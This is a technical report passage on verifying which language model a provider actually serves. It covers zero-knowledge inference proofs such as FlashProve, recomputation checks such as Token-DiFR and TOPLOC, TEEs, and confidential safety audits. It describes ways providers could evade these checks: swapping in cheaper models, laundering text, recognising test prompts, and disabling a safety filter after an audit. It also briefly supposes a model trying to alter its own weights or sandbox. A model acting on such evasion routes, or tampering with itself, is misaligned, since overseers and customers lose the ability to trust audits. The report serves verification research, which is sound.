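The checker must choose *r* after the provider has fixed *C*. A provider who knew *r* in advance could change the second column from (22, 50) to (27, 48), and the check would pass because 2·27 + 5·48 is also 294.

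Proof systems do this arithmetic in a finite field, which here means keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed prime number. The chance that a wrong result passes is then at most one divided by that prime, or less than one in 10¹⁹ for FlashProve's 64-bit prime. The savings grow with the size of the matrices. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications of single numbers, while checking the result takes about 50 million.

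This shortcut doesn't work for a secret model, because the checker has to read both matrices and one of them contains the weights. Many proof systems get around this with the sumcheck protocol, which Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference*, set out in detail. Continuing with the correct result, the checker picks two more random numbers, *s* = (1, 3), and boils the claim down to a single number:

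*rCs* = 253·1 + 294·3 = 1,135

This should equal *rA* = (17, 24) multiplied by *Bs* = (23, 31):

17·23 + 24·31 = 391 + 744 = 1,135

The provider draws a straight line through each pair, *a*(*t*) = 17 + 7*t* and *b*(*t*) = 23 + 8*t*, and sends the checker their product:

*g*(*t*) = 391 + 297*t* + 56*t*²

The checker confirms that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 1,135, then picks a random *t*, say 10, and computes *g*(10) = 8,961. The provider then only has to prove that *a*(10) = 87 and *b*(10) = 103, since 87·103 = 8,961. Each of these values is a weighted sum of the entries in one matrix, and the provider can prove it from the commitment to that matrix without revealing the entries. If the provider had sent a false *g* to support a false total, the checker would catch it unless *t* happened to be one of at most two values.

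For matrices 4,096 wide, this takes 12 rounds, each halving the problem. A zero-knowledge system also has to mask numbers like 87 and 103, because they would reveal a little about the weights each time.

### From one multiplication to a whole answer

Some steps in a language model, such as turning scores into probabilities, are awkward to express as additions and multiplications. For these steps, provers use a table of all the valid input-output pairs and prove that every pair the model used is in the table.

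Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a paper on a competing system, summarises how FlashProve combines these parts. Together with the usual construction of such proofs, that gives roughly this procedure:

1. The provider converts the model into a version that uses only whole numbers and lookup tables.
2. It commits to the converted weights and publishes the commitment.
3. For each request, it runs the whole-number model and keeps the intermediate results, which cryptographers call the witness.
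4. It encodes the witness and commits to it with Merkle trees.
5. It hashes the commitments, the request and the answer, and uses the hash as a source of random challenges.
6. It uses these challenges to prove that the arithmetic is right and the lookups match the tables.
7. It opens the commitments at random positions, so that the checker can test whether they contain properly encoded data.
8. The customer's software recomputes the challenges, checks the equations and the openings, and accepts or rejects the answer.

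Step 5 replaces a live checker. The provider can't know the challenges until it has fixed the witness, and changing the witness changes the challenges. But the provider can retry without limit, so each attempt to cheat must have a minuscule chance of success.

None of the steps depends on which machine did the work. Song makes the same point about a related system, whose proof shows that the provider has a valid record of the computation but not which GPU carried it out. The loading claim therefore matters much less. If model B happened to write exactly what A would have written, the proof would be valid and the customer would have lost nothing. The proof also supports the delivery claim, because it fails if a router has edited the text.

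### The test on Llama 4 Maverick

Anthropic tested FlashProve on a version of Meta's open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick that a third party had rounded to 4 bits. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only part of the network, about 16 billion of the 400 billion parameters. The figures below are Anthropic's own. Most come from the Help Net Security article, but the batch size comes from Solberg and the time for a single request comes from Merbaum and colleagues.

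| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Hardware | One 80-gigabyte H100 GPU and 24 processor cores |
| Proving speed, 24 requests at a time | About 110 tokens per second |
| Time to prove one request alone | 58.8 seconds |
| Proof size for 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Checking time | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 seconds on one |
| One-off commitment to the weights | 39 minutes |
| Size of the commitment | 6.5 MB |
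| GPU time compared with ordinary prompt processing | About 72 times, or 94 at the heaviest load |

The proof is about 10,000 times smaller than the model's weights, which take up roughly 200 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. It is still a large download for a page or two of text, but the customer can check it without a GPU.

The provider can use one commitment for at most 688,127 batches, because hiding the weights requires mixing in secret random numbers. At 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, after which the provider has to take another 39 minutes to make a new commitment.

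Proving is slow partly because GPUs are designed for fast, low-precision arithmetic, while proofs use finite fields, which need exact arithmetic on larger numbers. The witness is also very large. For a text of 16,384 tokens, the prover in Solberg's system has to encode and hash about 640 billion numbers, counting both the witness and the weights.

The overhead of 72 to 94 times is relative to vLLM processing the same prompts on eight H100s. It excludes generating the reply, which takes far more time per token. In one of Solberg's tests with a 32-billion-parameter model, SGLang processed 4,096 tokens in 0.46 seconds, then took about 0.6 seconds to generate 15 more. The overhead for a long reply would therefore probably be lower, but it would still be far too high for most providers to prove every answer.

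Providers could prove a random sample of requests instead of all of them. Proving 1% of requests would add GPU time equal to about 70% to 90% of what the provider already spends on reading prompts. Suppose a provider uses a cheaper model for 10% of its answers, and customers ask for proofs of 30 random answers after receiving them. The chance that at least one of the 30 came from the cheaper model is 96%. Sampling works only if customers treat a missing proof as a failure.

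Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic has not announced any use of FlashProve in its commercial services. The repository describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact. The code handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, much less than a typical long conversation, and works only with mixture-of-experts models.

### What a valid proof leaves open

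To rely on the file claim, customers still need to get the commitment from someone they trust to identify the model, as with a model hash. Liang and colleagues assign this to a registrar, who examines the model before anyone uses it. For an open-weight model, Solberg's commitment is a plain hash that anyone can recompute from the public files. FlashProve's commitment contains secret random numbers, so the files alone aren't enough to recompute it.

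A proof also covers only the positions it checks. By default, FlashProve checks only the token that follows the text in the window. If B wrote the first 199 tokens of a reply and A supplied only the last, a proof for the last token would still be valid. An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply. Anthropic measured no difference in speed, probably because the model computes a prediction at every position anyway. Even with this policy, a provider could cut a reply short, and the proof would be valid for the shorter reply.

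FlashProve assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Most chatbots instead choose at random among the likely tokens, and FlashProve cannot check that the choice was fair.

The software could also contain mistakes. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is sound and hides the weights. These proofs cover the repository's slow verifier, written in Lean, but not its fast one, written in C++. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but a bug in the fast one could still make it accept a false proof. A customer with a lot at stake could run both. The program that generates the proofs the verifiers check has no formal guarantee either. A bug there shouldn't get a false answer past a correct verifier, but it could leak the weights.

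### The proof is about a whole-number copy

FlashProve's most serious practical problem is that it proves a different calculation from the one providers normally run. Ordinary inference uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many other requests the GPU is handling. A tiny difference can change which token scores highest, and every later token then depends on the changed text.

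Anthropic's researchers scored 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference, and none matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. This is expected because, in another of their tests, the whole-number model's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. If each position had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, a 100-token reply would match throughout about once in 1,100 attempts. An honest provider that serves the floating-point model would therefore fail the strict check almost every time.

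The provider could avoid this by serving the whole-number model itself, as Solberg proposes for Sable. On Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's version chose the same top token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher, compared with 0.7% higher for a common 8-bit format. The effect on practical tests was smaller, with two Qwen3 models staying within 1.6 points of the originals on a multiple-choice exam and 1.7 points on maths problems. Solberg's serving software generated text as fast as the 8-bit version for one user and at 79% of its speed for 32 users. Customers might well accept this, but they would get a slightly different model from the one Qwen published, and someone would have to vouch for the conversion.

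FlashProve's optional policy instead accepts tokens that are close enough to the top choice. The threshold matters a great deal because different models often agree on the next word, so text from a cheap model, B, may pass a check against the advertised model, A. Song calls it "laundering" when a provider writes a reply with B and then runs A over it to get the evidence. This would be pointless for a provider that proves every answer, since each proof costs far more than honestly running A. But a provider that proves only the answers customers challenge could write everything with B and hope that the challenged ones pass.

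Song also objects that a failed proof can leak information. If rounding sometimes prevents an honest provider from producing a proof, then whether the provider succeeds depends on the model's hidden calculations, and an attacker could learn something about those calculations by sending many requests.

Song's FlashProve-Next tries to avoid the whole-number copy. The server runs its usual floating-point software and records the intermediate results. A separate program then picks random pieces of the calculation and proves that each is correct within normal rounding error. With the default settings, it needs 315 samples to catch a provider that gets at least half of the computation wrong, with each piece weighted by how much work it takes. A provider that gets slightly less than half wrong is within the limit. Lowering the limit to 10% requires 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving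 work.

Song acknowledges that a trick could skip about 70% of the work of processing a prompt and stay below the limit, though nobody has measured how it would affect the answers. The largest complete proofs are for much smaller models than Maverick. One, for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds. Song has not yet shown that this newer version of the prover hides the weights.

### Other systems

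Progress has been fast. In 2024, the zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model. Solberg calculates that FlashProve takes about one fiftieth as long per token and active parameter, although newer GPUs account for part of the difference. On Maverick, the earlier VerInf system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's technical report, which Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) summarises.

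The table compares FlashProve with other recent systems. The hardware and the statements proved differ, so the speeds are only a rough guide.

| System and developer | Largest model tested | What a proof covers | Reported speed | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve (Anthropic and others) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | By default, one token after a text of 1,024 | 110 tokens per second, one H100 | Yes |
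| Sable (MoonMath.ai) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion | Whole reply, including random choices and where it stops | 44 tokens per second, one RTX PRO 6000 | No |
| Attestable (company figures) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | Answers within a 16,000-token window | 53 tokens per second, one H100 | Yes |
| DeepProve (Lagrange Labs and universities) | Gemma 3, 270 million | Whole reply | 86 tokens per minute, no GPU | Yes |
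| NANOZK (University of Southern California) | GPT-2, 124 million | Each layer separately | 8.6 minutes for 12 layers, no GPU | Yes |

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) works with much smaller models than FlashProve, but its proof is more useful because it covers every token of a reply. Checking the proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the proving over several machines raised the top speed from 174 to 1,855 tokens per minute.

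Sable comes closest to what a suspicious customer would want, because its proof covers the entire reply. To make the random choices checkable, Sable derives them from a number that the customer helps set. But the proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 megabytes, and it isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights, and therefore recommends the system for open-weight models. A proof of this size costs 6.4 cents at public rental prices.

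Wang (2026), in *NANOZK*, splits the proof by layer. The headline figure of 43 seconds is for a single layer, but most of that is preparation that later requests can reuse, after which a layer takes about 6 seconds. Splitting the proof also lets a customer check only the layers that affect the output most, though Wang warns that this isn't a security guarantee because someone could tamper with the unchecked layers.

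Attestable announced its system in August 2026. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the company calls its results alpha benchmarks, and the company had not published its code by November. If the figures are accurate, Attestable can prove the computation behind a mid-sized model's text about as fast as some services generate text from such a model.

Open-weight models allow a method that needs much less computation, in which the customer's computer does part of the work. In Maverick, a system built by Merbaum and colleagues, the server does the matrix multiplications and sends back the results. The customer's computer checks them with a faster relative of Freivalds' algorithm and does the remaining steps itself. With Llama 4 Maverick, the 400-billion-parameter model that shares the system's name, a laptop without a separate GPU produced 7 to 15 checked tokens per second,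 and the server did almost no extra work. The method needs a fast internet connection and public weights, so it can't replace FlashProve for closed models. Statistical checks that recompute an answer also need less computation than a full proof, but customers of closed models can't run them without the weights.

### What still needs a TEE

FlashProve proves the computation without requiring trust in the hardware, but it doesn't keep the customer's prompt secret from the provider, who has to read it to run the model and make the proof. "Zero knowledge" here means that the proof is meant to hide the weights from the customer. That protection is incomplete, because FlashProve doesn't hide the model's architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes might leak something about the weights.

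A clinic sending patient notes to a cloud server would therefore still need a TEE or have to trust the operator. A model owner whose weights run on somebody else's machines is in the same position, because the machine that makes the proof needs the weights in readable form. Anthropic's work on trusted virtual machines is aimed at these two problems. A proof also can't show that the operator deleted a prompt or never copied it, since it covers only how the answer follows from the input.

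Cryptography can hide the prompt too, but fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it can't read, can require orders of magnitude more computation than the original task. Merbaum and colleagues offer a less demanding privacy mode for open-weight models, in which the customer adds random-looking numbers to the data before sending it and removes their effect from the results. Every matrix multiplication then needs its own exchange of messages, which is too slow over most internet connections. They suggest using this mode inside a data centre, where a GPU in a TEE could send most of its work to ordinary GPUs and check the results.

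A TEE and a proof could also each provide some protection if the other failed. If an operator extracted a key from the clinic's server, as Chuang and colleagues did with Intel's chips, the patient notes would be exposed, but the proofs would still show which model had answered. Running the prover inside a TEE could be slow, because FlashProve moves the weights through the GPU one layer at a time and confidential mode slows this copying. At the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured on B200 GPUs, copying 200 gigabytes would take 20 to 57 seconds with encryption and 4 seconds without.

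## Checking a provider by recomputing its answers

A customer who has neither an attestation report nor a proof can still compare a provider's answers with what the model the provider claims to run should produce. The evidence is statistical. The stronger methods usually need a trusted copy of the model, while the weaker ones need only an account with the provider.

### Testing through the API alone

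Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried the main tests of this kind against several ways of cheating. The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Models usually gave the right family name, but fewer than 5% of their answers about size or rounding were correct. A provider could often change the family name a model gave by adding a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA".

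Another test uses a classifier trained on each model's writing style. Earlier researchers found that such classifiers identify the right model about 98% of the time, or about 80% when the choice is between a larger and a smaller model from the same family. When Cai and colleagues used them to distinguish four models from 8-bit versions of the same models, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.

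Standard exams were not much help either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. A provider can also recognise well-known exam questions and send only those to the genuine model.

A more careful method, model equality testing, compares a batch of answers from the API with a batch from a trusted copy and estimates whether both could come from the same model. It had some success detecting 8-bit versions of 70-billion-parameter models. But when the provider used the 8-bit version for only 20% of answers, the test detected this about 5% of the time, which is also its false-positive rate.

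The strongest software test compares log probabilities, which show how likely each token was according to the model. The test is sensitive enough to detect rounding, but the auditor needs a copy of the model and the provider has to reveal its log probabilities. In March 2025, Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock did not reveal theirs.

Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test reliably catches a determined provider, and that TEEs are the most robust solution if providers adopt them. In their test on an H100, a TEE reduced throughput by 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with a single request. They published this in April 2025, before other researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel's server chips.

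Newer work has not removed the basic difficulty. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) still describes output-only audits as fragile against realistic cheating, and tries using the reasoning summaries that some services show. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses the mixing problem by estimating what share of a relay's answers come from a substitute model.

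### Measured cases

Even weak tests can catch careless cheating. *Real Money, Fake Models* tested 24 model endpoints from three unofficial resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, and three more gave answers suspiciously far from the official model's. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on a medical exam through Google's API, but only about 37% through the resellers. The study treats a fingerprint that matches another model as evidence of substitution, not proof, and notes that an unstable service could also produce bad answers. Substitution can also affect research, since 187 papers had used this kind of reseller.

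Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues report in *DiFR* (2025) that some ordinary hosting companies' versions of the open-weight model Kimi K2 were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version in how they called tools. Misconfiguration could explain this as easily as deliberate substitution could.

### Why the same model gives different answers

A more direct test is to run the same prompt through a trusted copy of the model and compare the answers word for word. Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 prompts and two small open-weight models, always taking the highest-scoring token. The commercial services' outputs never exactly matched those of the trusted copies.

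One cause, as with FlashProve, is that floating-point rounding makes a total depend slightly on the order of addition. A forum summary, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an extreme example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first sum, the computer doesn't have enough digits to keep the 0.1 next to such a large number.

The order varies because a server handles several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up long sums. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) calls varying batch size the largest source of the problem. The problem isn't unique to GPUs, according to a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that Willison (2025) quotes. When the company sent the same prompt 1,000 times to the model Qwen3-235B, always choosing the most likely token, it got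 80 different answers.

Thinking Machines also wrote software that splits the sums in the same way for every batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that exact comparison still requires the provider and the checker to use the same hardware and software. Using other GPUs, or dividing the model among them in another way, brings the differences back.

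In mixture-of-experts models, other people's requests can also affect which experts process yours, because each expert can handle only so many tokens at once. Most chatbots choose among likely tokens at random, so two runs would differ even with perfect arithmetic.

### Token-DiFR

Token-DiFR, one of two methods in *DiFR*, avoids these problems by not generating a second answer. The checker feeds the provider's finished text into a trusted copy of the model and finds which token the copy would have chosen at each position, given the provider's text up to that point. One different token therefore doesn't disrupt the rest of the comparison.

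To deal with random choices, the checker reproduces the randomness. Serving programs such as vLLM add random noise to each token's score and pick the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same noise. For each possible token *i*, the checker computes

*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* · *g*ᵢ

where *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's score, *T* is the temperature and *g*ᵢ is the noise. It then subtracts the total for the provider's token from the highest total.

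Suppose "cat" has the highest total, 5.30, and "dog" has 5.29. The difference is 0 if the provider wrote "cat" and 0.01 if it wrote "dog", and rounding could easily explain a difference of 0.01. A token with a total of 2.30 would give a difference of 3, which is much harder to explain. Token-DiFR caps very large differences, averages over many tokens, and compares that average with those from setups known to be honest.

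The provider and checker agreed on more than 98% of tokens when both were honest. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, with honest setups on two types of GPU. Each figure is the chance that a batch of tokens from the faulty setup looks worse than an honest batch, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
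|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 97.8% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Stored conversation data rounded to 8 bits | 83.2% | 92.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Wrong seed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 52.8% | 55.6% | 62.4% | 76.9% |

A checker who tolerates only 1% false alarms needs more text, about 1,000 tokens to detect the 4-bit weights and 10,000 to detect the rounded conversation data. The small temperature change became detectable within a few thousand tokens when the checker used the same hardware and software as the provider. Karvonen and colleagues did not test a smaller substitute model, but it should be easier to detect than a rounded copy of the correct model.

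A November 2025 audit tested five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 tokens of output from each. Groq's results were close to those of the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were further from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older template for formatting prompts, which probably explains much of their difference. A large difference from the reference therefore doesn't prove that a service is cheating or that its answers are worse.

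That audit used a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely token and no seed is needed. A dishonest provider could run the genuine model for temperature-zero requests and a cheaper one for everything else. To check normal traffic, customers must be able to set the seed, and the checker must know the provider's exact sampling method.

### Compact records of the model's internal state

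The output text is relatively weak evidence of which model ran, because a rounded model often picks the same token as the original. Activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes, can differ even when the token is the same. Storing them all would take a lot of space, so *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider keep only the 128 largest from the last layer for every 32 tokens. Large values are also less affected by rounding errors.

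The provider stores these values as the coefficients of a polynomial whose curve passes through all 128 points. This takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full set of activations. The checker runs the finished text through a trusted copy of the model, finds the 128 largest activations, and compares them with the values from the polynomial, allowing for small differences.

In tests with four models and 2,000 prompts, TOPLOC accepted every honest record and rejected every record from a different model. It also detected hidden instructions, including one telling the model to praise tacos, and gave no false alarms when the provider and checker used different GPUs. Honest and dishonest results were harder to distinguish with 8-bit arithmetic, where the gap between them was small.

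Karvonen and colleagues' second method, Activation-DiFR, uses random projections to compress the activations into a few numbers. It needed two tokens to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly and 16 to detect rounded conversation data. For the same accuracy, it used 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC.

Both kinds of record show that the right model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text, so a provider could pass off B's text as A's by running A over it. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would save no money because the provider still has to run A. But they also say that a model typically processes finished text three to five times faster than it generates new text, so the provider might save money after all. Token-DiFR is better protected against this because, with the seed fixed, B would often choose different tokens from A.

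### Opening random parts of the computation

All these methods require the checker to have the weights. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, avoid this by having the provider publish a commitment to the weights. For each answer, the provider also commits to all the activations. The check then works backwards through the network:

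1. The checker picks a random unit in the output layer.
2. The provider reveals that unit's activation, the activations that feed into it, and the weights connecting them.
3. The checker recomputes the unit's activation from these numbers.
4. The checker picks one of the inputs at random and repeats the process until it reaches the first layer.

For Llama 2 7B, committing to the activations took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12 milliseconds. The proof was about 3.4 megabytes. On the same machine, zkLLM, which is much slower than FlashProve, took 388 seconds to make a full proof.

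The check is faster but gives a weaker guarantee. It distinguished Llama 2 7B's chat version from the base model on every path tested, and attempts to forge activations failed on all of about 3.5 million paths. But if a provider altered a single activation in a layer with 4,096 units, one random path would have at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding it. A 95% chance would take about 12,000 paths, or about 40 gigabytes at 3.4 megabytes each. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating with language models as an open problem.

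Each proof also reveals some of the weights, so a closed-model provider could not safely produce many proofs. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a related scheme that turns the activations into a polynomial and opens it at points the checker chooses.

Anchuri and colleagues describe a method that takes less computation but requires two providers running the same model, at least one of them honest. When the answers differ, the providers repeatedly halve the disputed part of the computation until they reach a single step, and the checker redoes that step.

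### Hiding the test from the provider

Pal and colleagues hide tests in the customer's prompt so that the provider can't behave well only when tested. Their method applies where the customer already hides the prompt with cryptography. The customer inserts three secret test tokens at random positions and prevents them from affecting the real prompt. The provider returns scores for every position, and the customer compares the scores for the test tokens with those a trusted party computed earlier.

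Honest runs differed by at most about 11 on the scale used. An 8-bit version of the model differed by at least 3,499, and a model with one extra training step differed by at least 471. However, the provider could skip part of the prompt and hope that the skipped part contained no test token. With a 100-token prompt, skipping one token would go unnoticed 97% of the time, but it would save almost no computation. A larger drawback is that the cryptography that hides the prompt is slow.

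### What each method requires

| Method | Who needs the weights | What the provider must do | How it could still cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| API tests | Nobody for some tests, the checker for others | Answer requests | Recognise tests, or substitute only some answers |
| Token-DiFR | The checker | Let customers set the seed and disclose the sampling method | Run the right model only at temperature zero, if that is all anyone checks |
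| TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR | The checker | Save a record of activations, about 8 bytes per token for TOPLOC | Write with a small model and run the large one over the text |
| Random paths | Only the provider | Commit to the weights and to every computation | Alter a few activations |
| Hidden test tokens | The provider and whoever makes the list | Run the model on encrypted prompts | Skip part of the prompt |

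Cheating is hardest for the provider when the checker selects ordinary answers at random after they have been sent, because the provider can't go back and use a better model for them. This requires customers or an auditor to keep the prompts and answers, which may be private.

### Catching a false hardware report

Recomputation can expose a forged attestation report because it doesn't rely on the chip's key. In the earlier example, a provider used a stolen Intel key to issue receipts naming model A while model B answered. If A's weights are public, an auditor can take some of these receipts with their prompts and answers, run the text through A, and find that the tokens differ too much from A's choices.

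The provider would have to add the seed and temperature to its records, since an AIR receipt contains neither. A mismatch could be caused by a stolen key, a bug in the approved program, an adapter that the program failed to hash, or something harmless such as an old prompt template, and recomputing the answer would not show which.

An operator with a stolen key could run A correctly on an unprotected machine and copy every prompt. The auditor's recomputed answers would still match because the originals came from A. Recomputation can therefore support a hardware report's evidence about the model, but not its evidence about privacy.

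### Checking a model with secret weights

For a closed model, the provider can do the recomputation itself if the auditor has a reason to trust the result. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the provider publishes a commitment to its model and, while answering, commits to the scores behind each token choice. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and asks for evidence only afterwards. The provider must then use a TEE or a cryptographic proof to show how far the scores were from those of the full-precision model.

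In Guo and colleagues' example, a provider cheats on 10% of requests, and the test detects only 1% of the false answers, with no false alarms. Auditing about 3,000 requests would still give a 95% chance of catching the provider. Their prototype reduced serving throughput by about 1%. Guo and colleagues assume the provider is trying to save money and can't tell which requests come from the auditor.

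A TEE could run Token-DiFR in a similar way:

1. The provider publishes A's model hash and gives each customer a signed hash of the prompt, seed, settings and answer.
2. The auditor later chooses some of these records at random.
3. An approved program in a TEE loads the weights, confirms that they match A's hash, and checks the chosen answers.
4. The TEE signs the result and reveals nothing else.

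The weights stay secret, and the machines that serve customers don't need TEEs. They could even be TPUs, although different hardware would make small faults harder to detect. Without the hash check in step 3, a provider that used B for both serving and checking would pass.

The checking machine's location is harder to settle. A provider that houses the machine could extract the chip's key and sign false results, while an auditor that houses it could use a similar attack to steal the model's weights. A site that both sides can watch would reduce both risks, and guarding a few checking machines there would be much easier than guarding every server the provider uses.

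## Audits and international agreements: is the tested model the one in use?

A safety audit usually tests a model once, and the public then uses whatever the provider serves. If the weights are public, an auditor can download them, run the tests and publish the hash of the file. Auditors of closed models usually test through the API, which shows the provider their questions and gives them no evidence about which weights produced the answers. A confidential audit runs the test inside a TEE, so the auditor and provider don't have to reveal the test questions and weights to each other. The TEE can then sign a record of which model got which score.

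### Secret weights and secret tests

*Attestable Audits* divides the work among three programs, each of which runs in a TEE:

1. The preparation program, which is optional, rounds the weights to fewer bits and signs a record linking the hashes of the two versions.
2. The audit program receives the weights from the provider and the test from the auditor. Each of them first checks the TEE's attestation report, then encrypts its material so that only the TEE can read it. The program runs the test in a sandbox, so neither side's code can interfere with the signing. It then signs the hashes of the model and the test together with the score, and publishes the record in a public log.
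3. The serving program downloads the audit record, loads the model, and shuts down if the model's hash differs from the audited one. With each answer it signs a receipt that covers the model hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

(The paper's pseudocode for the audit program leaves the score out of the signed data. This is probably a slip, but in a system built exactly that way, somebody could change the score without invalidating the signature.)

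The public sees only a hash of the test. The auditor shows the test itself to a regulator, so users depend on the regulator to say whether the test is good.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, rounded to 4 bits, on AWS Nitro Enclaves, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, while an unprotected GPU running the unrounded model produced 202. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a factor of about 48. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with an ordinary processor that has no enclave. Most of the difference is because Nitro Enclaves can't use a GPU, and the enclave itself roughly doubled the cost. Asad and Grunseid later found losses of a few per cent for a large model on protected GPUs, which suggests that the same audit would be far cheaper today.

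The design lets a provider audit the rounded model and serve the original, on the grounds that the rounded model approximates the original. In the prototype, the rounded model scored 51.4% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and the original scored 58.9% on the GPU. Chance and different settings may explain part of that gap. The rates of toxic answers were almost the same (2.4% and 2.6%). But a dishonest provider might be able to train a model that behaves well only after rounding, so it is safer to audit the version that customers will use.

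### Google's pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a confidential audit of one of its commercial models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents it as the first such test of a secret model near the frontier. Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had tried the same software, PySyft, in 2024. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, that trial used only the old, public model GPT-2 and part of a public biology dataset.

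*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite running on a single H100 in confidential mode on Google's cloud, inside a virtual machine protected by TDX. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested the model with prompts on topics such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test, on harmful content in Singapore's context.

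Both sides may also want to keep some of their code secret. Google's inference code contains trade secrets, but an auditor needs to know that the code won't send the prompts elsewhere. PySyft lets each side black out parts of its code. The TEE then confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can use the network, and nothing runs until both sides approve. Google couldn't fully apply this method to Gemini, because rewriting the model to use only open-source functions would have taken too much work. AVERI accepted that some of the code would go unchecked.

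The pilot required more trust in Google than a suspicious auditor would like. Trask and colleagues explain that a TEE protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude. Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, and its own service signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the operating system image because the build uses private signing keys. Because TEEs are open to physical attacks, Imamura recommends running audits on a neutral host that has no reason to cheat either side.

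Most of these weaknesses concern the secrecy of the prompts. A more important problem for the public is that Trask and colleagues don't describe a published hash of the tested weights. Without one, the public can't check whether the tested model is the Gemini model that customers reach through the API. They also give no scores, running times or costs from the pilot, and their figure of less than 5% overhead comes from a 2023 NVIDIA post. They consider legal agreements and code review the main obstacles now, rather than computing.

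They also speculate that the TEE would halt a model that tried to alter its own weights or sandbox, because the hash would no longer match. Ordinary attestation wouldn't do this, because it measures software only at start-up.

### Following the hash from the audit to the answer

Suppose a model passes an audit and the signed record contains its hash. A customer who later gets a receipt for an answer with the same hash from a properly attested server has good evidence that the audited weights produced that answer.

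Imamura describes how to link the tested model to the one in use when the weights are secret but the server is open source. The server hashes the weights as it loads them, and customers can then see in the audit record how those weights scored. The record needs no nonce because it describes a finished computation, so the provider can show the same record to every customer. But if the chip maker revokes the firmware version that the audit ran on, the record becomes invalid and somebody has to rerun the test.

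A model hash identifies only the weights, but people use a whole system. The table shows how changes the provider makes after an audit affect the link between the tested model and the one in use.

| Change | Model hash | Does the audit result still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Splits the weight files differently | Usually changes | Yes |
| Fine-tunes the model | Changes | Unknown without a new test |
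| Adds an adapter that the server doesn't hash | Stays the same | Unknown without a new test |
| Writes a new system prompt | Stays the same | Unknown without a new test |
| Removes a filter that blocked harmful requests | Stays the same | No, if the filter was on during the test |
| Gives the model a new tool, such as a command line | Stays the same | Not for tasks that use the tool |

For example, an auditor might ask A for help with making a weapon while the provider's filter is on, and find that the system refuses almost every time. The provider later turns the filter off for a large business customer. The weights haven't changed, so the audit record and the receipts remain valid, but the system may now answer questions it refused in the test.

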